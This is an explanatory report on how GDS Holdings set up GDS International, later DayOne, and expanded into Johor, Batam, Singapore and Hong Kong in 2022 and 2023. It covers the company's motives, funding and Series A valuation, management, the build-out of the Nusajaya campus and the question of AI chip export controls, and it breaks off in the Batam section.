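# GDS International: its founding and its expansion into Southeast Asia, 2022 to 2023

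## GDS Holdings and its reasons for building outside mainland China

GDS Holdings (GDS), a data-centre operator based in Shanghai, held its business outside mainland China through GDS International (GDSI). GDS incorporated GDSI in the Cayman Islands in May 2022 under the legal name DigitalLand Holdings Limited, with headquarters in Singapore. GDSI has used the name DayOne since 1 January 2025. Its first projects were in Hong Kong, the Malaysian state of Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam. Johor and Batam are both a short distance from Singapore.

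The company interests people who follow AI computing mainly because of its size and origins. By September 2026 it had about 962 megawatts (MW) of capacity in service and about 1,328 MW under construction across ten markets, according to *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), an article on DayOne's share prospectus by the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西. It grew out of a Chinese group while the United States was tightening its limits on the sale of advanced AI chips to China, which raises the question of whether GDS went abroad so that Chinese firms could use chips they could not import.

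### What a data-centre landlord sells

In colocation, a data-centre company rents out computer rooms with electricity, cooling and upkeep, and customers install and run their own servers. Colocation brought in 85% of GDS's revenue in 2022, according to the company's annual report for that year, included in its *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2023). Most of the rest came from managed services.

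The biggest tenants are hyperscale customers, meaning cloud and internet companies that rent capacity by the megawatt. Megawatt figures here refer to IT capacity, the power available to customers' computers, excluding power for cooling and other overheads. GDS also reports net floor area in square metres (sqm), which counts only the computer rooms.

A landlord like GDS may know little about what its tenants compute. When an analyst asked about AI demand on GDS's March 2024 earnings call, William Huang, the founder and chief executive, replied that customers keep such things confidential (GDS, 2024). He inferred that some of the demand was for AI because customers were requesting racks with a high power density.

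GDS starts a project by securing land or a building, permits and a power supply. It then looks for an anchor, a large first customer whose order justifies construction. Loans to the individual project cover much of the cost. In November 2022, GDS (2022) told investors that it planned to borrow about 60% of its construction spending for 2023. GDS builds in phases, and each contract has a delivery date, so the company can delay spending if the customer agrees to start later. Revenue grows as the customer moves its equipment in, typically over 12 to 24 months. A customer that moves in more slowly may pay only a contractual minimum, or may renegotiate.

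In mid-2022, GDS was not yet earning revenue from roughly 241,000 sqm of the space it had sold, about two-fifths of the total. It had 504,383 sqm in service, meaning ready for customers. Contracts covered 95.6% of that area (the "committed" share), but only 68.5% was generating revenue (the "utilised" share), according to Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese colo Q2 2022 results*. Customers had also signed for about 64% of another 163,102 sqm under construction.

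### The parent company in 2021 and 2022

GDS was founded in 2001, according to *Chinese data centre operator GDS sees Singapore as hub*, Li's July 2022 interview with Huang in the *South China Morning Post*. Its shares trade on Nasdaq and in Hong Kong. In mainland China, it concentrates on Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen, Guangzhou, Chengdu and Chongqing and their surrounding areas. Its clients include Alibaba, Tencent and Amazon Web Services.

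GDS's growth was expensive. Revenue rose from RMB5.7 billion in 2020 to RMB7.8 billion in 2021 and RMB9.3 billion in 2022, while the net loss grew from RMB669 million to RMB1,191 million and then RMB1,266 million. At the end of 2022 the company owed RMB42.9 billion (US$6.2 billion). GDS disclosed that two customers supplied 45% of its revenue that year.

GDS's largest shareholder is STT GDC, and some of GDS's loan agreements allow the lender to demand early repayment if STT GDC's stake falls too far. STT GDC is a Singapore company that runs data centres there and elsewhere, so GDS had an owner with first-hand knowledge of the Singapore market. Huang and the finance chief, Daniel Newman, did not mention that connection when they presented the foreign strategy to investors in 2022.

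### The reasons GDS gave

Huang told Li that the impetus to build abroad came from customers who were expanding in Southeast Asia and needed somewhere to keep their data. In August 2022, GDS (2022) told investors that customers from its home market were putting more emphasis on international growth, particularly in Southeast Asia, and in November Huang added that they were asking for GDS's support. Newman said on the November call that the logic was the same as in China, where GDS also tries to be present wherever its customers have a critical mass of demand. A tenant it already knows also makes a foreign project less risky for GDS, which builds with borrowed money and waits a year or two for full rent.

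Within Southeast Asia, GDS chose Johor and Batam mainly because of a shortage in Singapore, which by Huang's estimate made up almost half of the region's market.

In 2019 the Singapore government told the industry that it was pausing the growth of data centres. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, in its *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), described the pause as a temporary halt to releasing state land for data centres and to developing them on existing state land. The ministry gave the pace of building as its reason, since data centres use a great deal of water and electricity. Over the previous five years the government had approved 14 data centres on industrial state land, with 768 MW of IT capacity, compared with 12 with 307 MW in the five years before that.

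Singapore's government completed its review around the end of 2021. The country then had more than 70 data centres with a combined capacity of about 1,000 MW, and the Ministry of Trade and Industry announced in its *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022) that it would be more selective about new ones. On 20 July 2022 the Economic Development Board and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) opened a pilot round of applications that ran until 21 November. IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022) lists strict conditions, including that a data centre at full load could draw at most 1.3 units of energy for every unit that reached the computers.

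A year later the agencies chose four operators, GDS among them, to share about 80 MW, as they announced in EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected*. That is roughly half of what Singapore had approved in an average year over the five years to early 2021. Lifting the pause did not end the shortage, then, and Huang's forecast of August 2022, that Singapore would see almost no new supply for three years, was a reasonable one to build a business on. (Huang put the pause down to the government no longer allocating power, where the ministry's answer refers to land. For a developer the effect was much the same.)

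GDS responded by treating Singapore, Johor and Indonesia's Riau Islands, which include Batam, as one data-centre market, SIJORI for short. Batam is about 25 km from Singapore, and a causeway connects Johor to the city. Signals travel these distances with little delay, so a customer can keep its network connections in Singapore and put most of its servers in Johor or Batam.

Land and power are also cheaper there. w.media's *SIJORI Connect* (2023) emphasises Singapore's scarce land and costly electricity. It is a promotional trade article that draws on Jimmy Yu, GDS's senior vice president for international business, who also argued that moving early had given GDS its pick of the sites. But the article contains no prices, and in 2022 Huang talked to investors about whether land and power were available near Singapore and said very little about what they cost. Lower costs seem to have been a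 secondary attraction. The best figure on the financial appeal came in March 2024, when Newman said he expected the projects in Hong Kong, Johor and Batam to return between 10% and the low teens a year, after tax and before the effect of borrowing. He considered that quite favourable compared with what GDS could then achieve in China.

Huang also compared the plan to what GDS had already done in China, with Singapore as the city and Johor and Batam as its outskirts. Tight rules on energy use make it hard to get approval and power for a data centre in China's largest cities, and GDS had learned to place large sites at what it calls the edge of town, such as in Langfang, outside Beijing. GDS (2023) reported that a large internet company that already had equipment in Langfang ordered another 8.3 MW in the second quarter of 2023.

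The comparison is useful, but Langfang and Beijing are under one national government, whereas SIJORI spans three countries, each with its own laws and electricity system. GDS warned in its annual report for 2022 that political, economic or regulatory changes in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia could damage the business.

Weak demand at home made the plan more urgent. In August 2022 Huang described an extremely challenging year for companies in China, with customers suffering from the economic slowdown, Covid lockdowns and supply shortages. By November GDS had pushed almost 59,000 sqm of planned completions into 2023 or later, and a couple of large customers had asked for three years to move in instead of the two in their contracts. GDS expected to cut its construction spending in mainland China from about RMB6 billion in 2022 to RMB3.5 billion in 2023, and to double its spending abroad from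 RMB2 billion to RMB4 billion. Huang called the foreign business a "second growth engine" while the company waited for China to recover. In August 2023 he was still predicting a rebound, and in March 2024 he reported that demand had not yet picked up noticeably.

GDS acquired its first plots in Johor and Batam in 2021, a year in which its revenue grew by 36%, so the slowdown cannot explain why it began expanding into Southeast Asia. The slowdown led GDS to shift money and attention towards a plan it already had.

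### Who the customers were

GDS's first large customer in Johor was Chinese, as would be expected if GDS was following Chinese companies abroad. The customer, an internet company, awarded GDS a 64 MW order in the third quarter of 2022. In Hong Kong, however, GDS's first data centre had two anchor customers by August 2022, which Huang described as the largest Chinese cloud company and the largest global one. Newman told analysts that November that demand from home-market customers was a big advantage in new places, but he was also certain that GDS would win significant business from non-Chinese companies in Southeast Asia.

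By March 2024, GDS had reported more than 200 MW of commitments and reservations outside mainland China, from both global and Chinese customers. A global cloud provider had just taken all of the second Hong Kong project. GDS did not break down the total by customer group, so it is unclear which group accounted for more.

Customer concentration looks far higher in later figures. DayOne (2026) announced on 5 October 2026 that it had filed for a public share offering. 智东西 reported that, according to the prospectus, one unnamed customer accounted for nearly 70% of revenue in both 2025 and the first half of 2026. DayOne describes the customer as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. The Information, a technology news site, cited people familiar with the matter in identifying it as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. By September 2026, ByteDance had committed to 838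 MW at sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland for video services and e-commerce. Oracle, the American software and cloud company, was the second-largest customer, with about 15% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

None of this shows what share ByteDance had in 2022 or 2023. DayOne's revenue was US$178 million in 2024, US$484 million in 2025 and US$512 million in the first half of 2026, so most of the revenue behind the 70% came from space that tenants filled after GDSI's first two years. But The Information traces the relationship to 2020, when GDS won an order from ByteDance in China, and TikTok's shopping service was growing very fast in Southeast Asia in 2022. ByteDance also fits GDS's description of the tenant behind the Johor order, but so do other Chinese internet companies, and GDS did not name the customer when it announced the award.

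### Were AI chips a motive?

The order of events suggests that US chip controls were not GDS's original reason for building outside mainland China. GDS acquired land in Johor and Batam in 2021, set up GDSI in May 2022 and won its 64 MW order in Johor between July and September of that year. The United States did not issue its broad restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China until October 2022.

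GDS warned in its April 2023 annual report that the October 2022 controls could keep the company and its customers from obtaining technology critical to their operations, which might reduce demand for its data centres. It also disclosed that between 2020 and 2022 it had rented space to three Chinese companies on the US Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to provide companies on that list with some or all US-controlled goods. GDS did not present its foreign sites as a remedy in these warnings. Huang and Newman explained the international strategy at length in their prepared remarks of November 2022, a few weeks after the rules came out, but did not mention chips. This omission is only weak evidence that chips were not a motive, since a Nasdaq-listed company had good reason not to advertise one, and the dates are stronger evidence.

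US export controls on chips could still have affected which companies wanted space in Johor. The October 2022 rules restricted exports to China, so they did not cover chips sent to a data centre in Malaysia. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to buyers outside China if they or their ultimate parent company had their headquarters there. A Chinese company then needed a licence to send such chips to its own servers in Johor, but the rules did not stop it from renting computing time there on chips owned by a non-Chinese company.

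In March 2024, Huang told analysts that demand for AI computing already existed in China, but customers were waiting for chips, either Chinese ones or new Nvidia models such as the H20. In Southeast Asia, AI was "undoubtedly a big factor" behind demand, and GDS expected large new orders at both of its Johor campuses. Huang described the interest as coming from local and global technology companies as well as from China, and he did not say that Chinese firms were moving AI work to Johor because they could not do it at home.

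## How GDS International was set up, funded and managed

GDS incorporated GDSI, the holding company for its foreign business, on 18 May 2022, according to GDS's annual report for that year. GDS had acquired land in Johor and Batam in 2021, according to DayOne's *About us* page, so GDSI was a new owner for projects that GDS had already begun.

A holding company of this kind mainly owns other companies. Local subsidiaries own the data centres and borrow against them. Outside investors can buy shares in the holding company, which gives them a stake in the foreign business without exposure to GDS's debts and weak market in mainland China. The holding company can also borrow in its own name, reward managers with its own shares and eventually list on a stock exchange.

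GDS made little use of these options in the first two years. It owned all of GDSI throughout 2022 and 2023. In 2023 it brought in the Indonesia Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, but only as a partner in the Indonesian business. In March 2024 Newman told analysts on GDS's earnings call that GDSI's first sale of shares to outsiders had required GDS to set it up as a standalone company, with its own governance and agreed terms for dealing with its parent. He called this "quite a challenge". Much of the practical separation seems to date from the preparations for that sale, well after GDSI was incorporated.

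### Where the money came from

GDS disclosed in March 2024 that it had put about US$595 million into GDSI by the end of 2023. About US$411 million was share capital, which GDSI did not have to repay. The other US$184 million was loans from GDS and other sums that GDSI owed it.

In March 2024 GDSI had 330 MW in service and under construction, about a fifth of what GDS had in mainland China, and another 340 MW held for future development. Newman put the total cost of developing the 330 MW at about US$2.5 billion, or roughly US$7.6 million per MW. The per-MW figure is an average across several markets, so it is a poor estimate of the cost of any one site. GDSI had incurred about 40% of the total, or US$1 billion, by the end of 2023.

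Even if all of GDS's money went into construction, it covered only about 60% of the cost incurred by then and less than a quarter of the full US$2.5 billion. GDSI needed at least another US$400 million from elsewhere.

Most of that seems to have come from lenders, and the group's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much GDSI had borrowed. In its 2023 results, GDS (2024) reported debt of RMB46.4 billion and cash of RMB7.7 billion, or net debt of RMB38.7 billion. That was 8.5 times the group's adjusted EBITDA for the last quarter, annualized. Newman said the multiple would fall to 7.5 if he left out GDSI and assumed that it had repaid its parent's loans. That implies net debt of about RMB34 billion, RMB4.7 billion less than the group's figure. The repayment explains RMB1.3 billion of the difference. The remaining RMB3.4 billion, a little under US$500 million, should be roughly what GDSI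 owed to outside lenders, net of its cash. Newman's multiples are rounded, so the estimate could be off by US$50 million or more.

On 8 December 2023 GDS signed a loan of MYR1.27 billion (about US$272 million) to complete the first part of its main Johor campus, according to AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese lending abroad. The lenders were the Malaysian arms of UOB, OCBC, Standard Chartered and Bank of China. AidData puts Bank of China's share at US$68 million, exactly a quarter, so the figure may be based on an assumption that the four banks lent equal amounts. The loan was GDS's largest "green" financing up to then, according to Data Center Dynamics' *GDS secures $270m green financing for Johor data center*. GDSI had only three weeks to draw on it before the end of the year, and even the full amount would account for little more than half of the estimated debt, so GDSI must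 have had other borrowings.

### Results for 2023

GDSI lost money on its operations in 2023, while most of its capacity was still unfinished or filling up. Newman and Huang gave separate figures for the international business on the March 2024 call:

| 2023 | International | Rest of GDS |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | about RMB2.8 billion | RMB3.5 billion |
| Adjusted EBITDA | about −RMB100 million | about RMB4.7 billion |
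| Cash flow before financing | below −RMB3 billion | just below −RMB1 billion |
| New customer commitments | nearly 20,000 sqm | about 50,000 sqm |
| Space customers moved into | about 12,000 sqm | about 56,000 sqm |

The international business accounted for 44% of the group's capital spending and nearly 30% of its new orders. It spent much less than the RMB4 billion GDS had planned in November 2022. GDS set the budget for 2024 at RMB4 billion again, mostly to meet delivery dates it had promised to customers.

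The RMB2.8 billion is about US$400 million. If GDS also spent the RMB2 billion it had expected to spend abroad in 2022, the total for the two years is about US$700 million, roughly US$300 million less than the US$1 billion incurred by the end of 2023. Some of the difference was probably incurred before GDSI existed, and some may be for work GDSI had not yet paid for.

GDS International's adjusted EBITDA turned positive for the first time in the fourth quarter, as customers moved into the first data centres in Johor. The group's general and administrative expenses, before depreciation and share-based pay, rose by 21% that quarter to RMB135 million, which GDS attributed mainly to its international expansion. The group's adjusted EBITDA grew by 8.8% for the year, and Newman said it would have grown by two percentage points more without the international business.

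For 2024, Newman expected international revenue of about RMB1.1 billion, nearly a tenth of the group's total, and adjusted EBITDA of RMB100 million to RMB150 million. That is a margin of 9% to 14%, compared with 46% for the whole group in 2023. There was good reason to expect the margin to rise, because GDSI had more than 130 MW of committed and reserved capacity that was not yet earning revenue, much of it still unbuilt. However, reservations are less binding than signed commitments, and GDS did not say how much of this capacity was only reserved.

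### The first outside price

GDS would have struggled to keep funding this growth itself. It was trying to cut debt in its Chinese business from 7.5 times adjusted EBITDA to less than five within three years, and in 2023 it reported a net loss of RMB4.3 billion, mostly from a RMB3.0 billion write-down of existing data centres. Newman said the strategy was to limit how much of the parent's capital went abroad, and the amount GDS had allocated was the US$411 million of share capital.

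On 26 March 2024, GDS announced that a group of private equity investors had agreed to buy US$587 million of new shares in GDSI in a Series A funding round. The investors included Hillhouse, Rava Partners, Boyu, Princeville Capital and Tekne Capital. This was the first time outsiders had put a value on the whole of GDSI, and therefore on GDS's work abroad in 2022 and 2023.

The investors valued GDSI at US$750 million before their investment (the "pre-money" value). Their US$587 million brought the value of the company's shares to US$1,337 million. GDS had owned all the existing shares, so it kept 56.1% of the company (750 divided by 1,337), and the investors received the other 43.9%.

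GDS sold none of its own shares. The US$587 million went to GDSI, which was to use part of it to repay its loans from GDS as soon as the deal closed. Those loans stood at US$184 million at the end of 2023, so repaying that amount would leave about US$400 million for construction.

The deal valued the business at US$750 million. GDS had invested US$411 million of share capital in it, so its gain on paper was about 80%. GDS calculated that the valuation equalled about US$3.92 per American depositary share, the form in which its stock trades on Nasdaq. Huang, who told analysts that his first priority was a recovery in GDS's share price, presented the valuation as proof of how much value the expansion had already created.

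The investors were paying mainly for growth from data centres that GDSI still had to finish and fill. GDS valued the whole business at about US$2.3 billion, including the US$935 million of net debt that it forecast for GDSI at the end of 2024. It said this was around 24 times GDSI's forecast adjusted EBITDA for 2025, which implies a forecast of about US$95 million. The forecast for 2024 was only US$14 million to US$21 million.

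The US$750 million probably also overstates what GDS's own shares were worth. GDS held ordinary shares, while the investors bought convertible preferred shares. Each preferred share carried one vote and could be exchanged for one ordinary share, but it also had a liquidation preference, which typically entitles preferred shareholders to their money first if the company is sold or wound up. A pre-money value prices the ordinary shares as if they had the same protection. According to DayOne's 2026 prospectus, as 郑 reported in *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (2026), a sufficient majority of preferred shareholders can also require the company to begin a formal process for letting investors exit if it has not listed by the end of 2030.

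The Series A brought GDSI's share capital to about US$1.0 billion, or 40% of the US$2.5 billion cost of the 330 MW. That left 60% to borrow, the same proportion GDS had planned for its construction spending in 2023. GDS said GDSI could now complete the 330 MW without more money from its parent. The 340 MW held for future development would need further funding, and Newman told analysts GDSI was well placed to raise it.

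GDS's majority was thin from the start. GDSI planned to grant options over new shares equal to as much as 15% of those in issue when the deal closed. If the holders exercised all of them, GDS's stake would fall to about 48.8%, even without another funding round. The preferred shares were due to convert into ordinary shares once GDSI listed, subject to some conditions, so the parties were already preparing for a public offering.

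### The people in charge

Huang, who has been chief executive of GDS since 2002, was chairman of GDSI and kept both of his posts at the parent.

Jamie Khoo was GDS's chief operating officer from January 2019 and became chief executive of GDSI only after its first two years, 2022 and 2023. GDS (2024) announced her move on the same day as the Series A, to take effect when the deal closed. Her background in finance and in Singapore suited GDSI, which had its headquarters there and still had to raise a lot of money. She has an accountancy degree from the National University of Singapore and worked from 1996 to 2007 at ST Telemedia, the Singapore group that set up STT GDC, GDS's largest shareholder. She joined GDS in 2014 as deputy chief financial officer.

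It is unclear who, if anyone, was chief executive of GDSI before Khoo. Senior managers at GDS seem to have run the foreign business alongside other work. In February 2023 Yilin Chen was GDS's senior vice president for "product and service and Southeast Asia business". Chen also had a formal role in the mainland business as one of five executives whom GDS's board had chosen as shareholders of Management HoldCo, the Chinese company that owns GDS's Beijing and Shanghai subsidiaries. Jimmy Yu was senior vice president for international business in 2023. Newman, GDS's finance chief since 2011, explained GDSI's funding to investors.

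Huang said in March 2024 that GDS had assembled a standalone management team for the foreign business, but he named only Khoo. Newman stayed at GDS, as did Kejing Zhang and Yan Liang, the two senior vice presidents who took over most of Khoo's duties there. A version of GDS's *Management* page from after April 2024 does not list Chen, and it is unclear whether Chen moved to GDSI.

Huang and Khoo went on to lead DayOne as chairman and chief executive. DayOne (2024) announced that two members of GDS's board had also taken senior positions on its own board, Lim Ah Doo as co-chairman and Gary Wojtaszek, the former head of the American data-centre company CyrusOne, as vice-chairman. DayOne said that investors' independent directors made up more than half of its board and that it now ran its own operations, finances and technology.

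Huang was still chairman and chief executive of GDS, as well as chairman of DayOne, in 2026, according to Mingtiandi's *Indonesia Sovereign Fund Lifts DayOne Data Centres Capital Raise*. DayOne had to pay to end customer-support arrangements connected with its former parent. It gave that settlement and share-based pay as the two main reasons for its recent losses, 杨 reported in *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克* (2026).

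### From GDS International to DayOne

GDS gave up its majority in the next funding round. In October 2024 it announced that Coatue Management, an American investment firm, was leading a US$1 billion Series B that would reduce GDS's stake to about 37.6%, according to Bloomberg's *GDS Raises $1 Billion for Data Center Operations Outside China* (2024). The deal closed on 31 December 2024, and GDSI became DayOne the next day. When DayOne applied for a Nasdaq listing in October 2026, GDS held 19.4%, while Coatue and entities linked to Hillhouse each held about 19.5%. DayOne hoped to raise up to US$5 billion at a valuation of around US$20 billion. In November, Bloomberg reported that DayOne had paused the offering because investors doubted that the high valuations of AI infrastructure would last, according to 信報's *新加坡數據中心運營商DayOne傳暫緩美國IPO計劃* (2026). People familiar with the matter said DayOne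 had not made a final decision and the offering could still go ahead in 2027, according to 钛媒体's *受数据中心及市场担忧影响，DayOne据悉暂缓美国IPO计划*.

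## The Johor campus

GDSI's largest early project was at Nusajaya Tech Park, a business park in Johor a few kilometres from Singapore. At the end of 2023, nine-tenths of GDSI's in-service floor area was there.

On 15 July 2021, ten months before it created GDSI, GDS announced that it had agreed to buy undeveloped land in the park. It initially planned 54 MW of IT capacity on about 22,500 sqm of net floor area, according to Dunn's *GDS plans 54MW hyperscale data center campus in Johor, Malaysia* (2021). GDS expected to complete the first 18 MW in early 2024 and to sell the space mainly to its existing Chinese customers.

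The groundbreaking ceremony took place on 24 April 2022, and the schedule had hardly changed by then. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority's release *GDS Holdings ‘Breaks Ground’ On Hyperscale Data Centre Campus In Johor, Malaysia* (2022) still gives 2024 as the completion date for the first phase and mentions a second phase only as a possibility.

### The order that changed the plan

In August 2022, GDS told investors that it was confident of winning a few deals in Southeast Asia before the end of the year. By the end of September, it had won the first, a 64 MW order at Nusajaya from a Chinese internet company, confirmed by a letter of award (a formal notice that a supplier has won an order). GDS put the order's area at about 26,000 sqm in its results for that quarter. GDS's *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2022 Results* (2023) gives the area as 25,000 sqm and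 describes the order as an "anchor customer commitment".

Newman told analysts on GDS's November 2022 call that the order covered all three buildings in the first phase, for delivery in the second half of 2023. A single customer had therefore ordered more capacity than GDS had designed for the entire campus, and wanted it before the date GDS had set for the first 18 MW. Newman said GDS was speeding up its spending abroad to meet the contract. He added that some internet companies now ordered space closer to when they needed it, then moved in faster than cloud companies usually do.

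GDS took some risk by breaking ground at Nusajaya several months before it had a firm order, though in August 2023 Newman described its approach abroad as low-risk because it invested only with the backing of firm orders. It could hardly have met the customer's date if it had waited.

By November 2022, GDS had also secured enough resources at Nusajaya for 280 MW, about five times the 54 MW originally planned. It had probably bought or reserved more land by then, since the original site could hardly have held that much capacity, but it did not say how much of the 280 MW came from new land.

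Demand kept growing in 2023. In the second quarter, GDS obtained more power for its Johor buildings, which allowed it to enlarge an existing order. In November, GDS (2023) reported that customers had committed to 96 MW of the 160 MW in the first three phases of the campus.

### How GDS built it quickly

The first building opened on 10 August 2023, almost 16 months after the groundbreaking ceremony. GDS said in its announcement of the opening that it had delivered the building in 14 months, so it must have counted from about June 2022, when full-scale construction presumably began.

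GDS attributed the speed to prefabrication. A factory assembles cooling and electrical equipment into large modules while builders are still working on the site, and crews then connect the finished modules. In a conventional project, workers install much of this equipment piece by piece once the building is ready. On its August 2023 call, GDS (2023) said it had used its own power and liquid-cooling modules at Nusajaya, and had made the cooling modules in China and shipped them to Johor.

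The method also let GDS use suppliers and designs it already knew in a country where it had never built. GDS did not say how long a conventional building would have taken, so it is hard to tell how much time the modules saved. The large order must have helped too, since GDS could equip all three buildings without waiting to find tenants for each.

The modules use cold plates, which carry liquid across the hottest chips to remove heat. Newman said this costs slightly more to build than air cooling, but it uses less electricity, leaving more power to sell to customers. For example, a site with a 100 MW supply can sell about 71 MW if it needs 1.4 units of power for every unit that reaches the computers, and 80 MW if better cooling cuts that to 1.25 units. Newman did not expect the overall effect on GDS's returns to be very large.

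Malaysian agencies mainly helped GDS with information and coordination. MIDA and the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation run a joint Digital Investment Office, which answered GDS's requests for information during planning and supported it as the project went ahead. Two Johor state bodies, Invest Johor and the State Economic Planning Division, also helped. MIDA did not mention any subsidies or tax breaks in its release.

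Access to electricity probably mattered more. Huang claimed in August 2023 that GDS had obtained almost half of the power allocated in Johor so far, presumably meaning power for data centres. He did not say how GDS had secured it.

### What the investment figures cover

Data Center Dynamics reported at the groundbreaking that GDS would invest RM1.38 billion (about US$300 million) in the original 54 MW campus. At the opening in August 2023, Teo Nie Ching, Malaysia's deputy minister of communications and digital, put GDS's total investment in Johor at up to RM4.5 billion (US$981 million) over the next ten years, according to Digital News Asia's *China's GDS launches Nusajaya Tech Park Data Center Campus in Johor* (2023). She described the new campus as the first step towards that total.

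GDS's plans soon outgrew both figures. The first is equivalent to about RM25.6 million per MW. By November 2023 GDS had secured power for 268 MW in Johor. Building that much capacity at the same rate would cost about RM6.8 billion, one and a half times Teo's upper limit. The RM1.27 billion loan that GDS signed in December 2023 to complete the first part of the campus was almost as large as the entire original budget.

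### Opening and first use

At the opening, GDS (2023) described a first phase of three buildings with 69.5 MW of IT capacity and 22,500 sqm of net floor area. The buildings were standing, but GDS had not finished equipping all of them. Twelve days later, Newman told analysts that GDS would deliver the capacity by January 2024.

The first building entered service between July and September 2023, according to GDS's *Announcement of the Third Quarter 2023 Results* (2023). It had about 10,000 sqm and 23 MW. Customers moved into less than 4,000 sqm of GDS's space outside mainland China that quarter, so the building was still mostly empty at the end of September. Huang said all 23 MW was earning revenue by 22 November. This was much faster than the 12 to 24 months a large customer usually takes.

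Two Johor buildings entered service in 2023. On GDS's March 2024 call, Newman referred to "our first two data centers in Johor", although Huang said three had entered service there. GDS named the second building among those that entered service in the fourth quarter, and did not name the third in either quarter's results. Huang also said on the call that GDS had brought three data centres into service outside mainland China that year, and one of those was in Hong Kong.

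The floor area is only weak evidence for Huang's count. GDS had 21,783 sqm in service in Southeast Asia at the end of 2023, all of it at Nusajaya, which is close to the 22,500 sqm it had announced for all three buildings. But 22,500 sqm is exactly the figure in the 2021 design, and GDS probably repeated it at the opening without updating it. The first building alone had about 10,000 sqm, and the customer had ordered 25,000 to 26,000 sqm across the three.

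The campus probably grew from the planned 54 MW to 69.5 MW mostly because GDS built more floor space. The first building had about 2.3 kilowatts per square metre, slightly less than the 2.4 in the original design. On the same floor area, GDS would have had to fit 29% more power into each square metre, as it might for AI servers.

GDS did not report separately how much of its Johor space was earning revenue at the end of 2023, but its other figures give a range. It was earning revenue from 13,446 sqm outside mainland China and had only 2,420 sqm in service in Hong Kong. Johor must therefore have accounted for between 11,026 and 13,446 sqm, or 51% to 62% of the space in service in Johor.

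| Nusajaya campus | IT capacity | Net floor area |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, July 2021 | 54 MW | 22,500 sqm |
| First large order, third quarter of 2022 | 64 MW | 25,000–26,000 sqm |
| First phase as announced at the opening, August 2023 | 69.5 MW | 22,500 sqm |
| In service, end of 2023 | about 50 MW (estimate) | 21,783 sqm |
| Earning revenue, end of 2023 | 25–31 MW (estimate) | 11,000–13,400 sqm (estimate) |

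The capacity estimates assume that the second building had as much power per square metre as the first. On that basis, less than half of the 69.5 MW was earning revenue at the end of 2023. GDS was still well ahead of its original schedule, which was to finish 18 MW in early 2024. It also had about 16,800 sqm more under construction at Nusajaya. In late March 2024, Huang said the whole foreign business, including Hong Kong, had over 70 MW in service and earning revenue.

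### A second campus at Kempas

In November 2023, Huang announced that GDS had bought land for a second Johor campus, Kempas Tech Park, about 10 km from Nusajaya. GDS planned 108 MW for the first phase. With the 160 MW at Nusajaya, this accounted for the 268 MW of power GDS had secured for the next three years.

Huang said the distance suited cloud companies and other hyperscale customers. They often spread their equipment over several nearby sites so that a failure at one does not stop the whole service. GDS could now offer them two sites in Johor and, later, one in Singapore.

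Kempas was still a plan at the end of 2023. GDS did not list it among the projects it started building in the second half of the year. In March 2024, Newman said that work had begun on about 20 MW and that GDS hoped to get customer commitments over the next few quarters.

### What the first buildings show about AI

GDS promoted Nusajaya as a site for AI. In GDS's opening announcement, Huang said the campus would help the region become "a world-class AI computing hub". Later that month, he told analysts that one of the three buildings was for AI computing. Newman said AI demand seemed to be reaching GDS's foreign projects sooner than its Chinese ones.

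The cooling equipment partly supports these statements. A significant part of what GDS built in Johor used liquid cooling, and Huang said in November 2023 that customers at the first building required it. He later said that liquid cooling is the better choice above about 20 kilowatts per rack, a level that AI servers often exceed. But liquid cooling can also serve other dense equipment, and GDS did not disclose how many AI chips its customers had installed or what kind they were.

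The customer placed the first order in the third quarter of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT that November set off a rush for AI computing. The order could still have been for AI, because large internet companies were already using AI chips by then, for example to choose which videos and advertisements to show. GDS probably designed part of the first phase for AI, but how much AI computing took place there in 2023 is unknown.

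The campus later became a large AI site. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, an entry in the research group's directory of AI data centres, estimates its capacity in October 2026 at 473 MW and 584,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, which Epoch AI puts at about 2 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A chip twice as fast counts as two, so the campus could have far fewer than 584,000 physical chips. Epoch AI bases the estimate on company statements, assumptions about which chips were available, and satellite and drone images, which it uses partly to infer power from cooling equipment.

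That estimate does not describe the campus in 2023. According to Epoch AI, land clearing for the buildings it counts began in June 2023. It estimates that the first two buildings were running by the end of 2024, with 50 MW and 34,000 H100-equivalents, and dates most of the remaining capacity to 2026.

Epoch AI's estimates work out at 680 H100-equivalents per MW for 2024 and about 1,230 for October 2026, because newer chips do more computing with the same power. Scaling the 2026 figure down to the size of the first buildings would therefore overstate their computing capacity. Even at the 2024 rate, the 23 MW building in full use by November 2023 would have had about 16,000 H100-equivalents, and only if the customer had filled it with AI chips.

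Epoch AI leaves the three first-phase buildings out of its total for the campus because of reports that no data centre in the region could handle large-scale AI computing before the second phase. Those reports are hard to reconcile with Huang's statement that one of the three was for AI, unless that building was too small to count as large-scale. If it did hold AI servers, Epoch AI's total is probably a few percent too low.

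## Batam, Singapore and Hong Kong

At the end of 2023, GDSI's only working data centre outside Johor was in Hong Kong. It had just started building in Batam. In Singapore it had won permission to build but had not chosen a site.

### Batam: land and a ceremony

In November 2021, four months after its land deal in Johor, GDS acquired a site in Nongsa Digital Park, a technology park on Batam. Data Center Dynamics reported that the company planned two buildings with 28 MW of IT capacity and about 10,000 sqm of net floor area. Some press reports gave the 10,000 sqm as the size of the land. The plan was about half the size of the original plan for Nusajaya.

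GDS holds its land in Batam on weaker terms than in Johor, where it owns its plots at Nusajaya outright. In Batam's free trade zone, companies effectively lease land from the governing authority. According to its 2023 annual report (*Form 20-F*), GDS has a "right to build" and a "license to use" that both expire in January 2044. Hyperscale contracts usually run for three to ten years, so GDS has time for at least two full contracts. But unless the authorities extend the permits, each year of delay shortens the time GDS can earn rent from the buildings.

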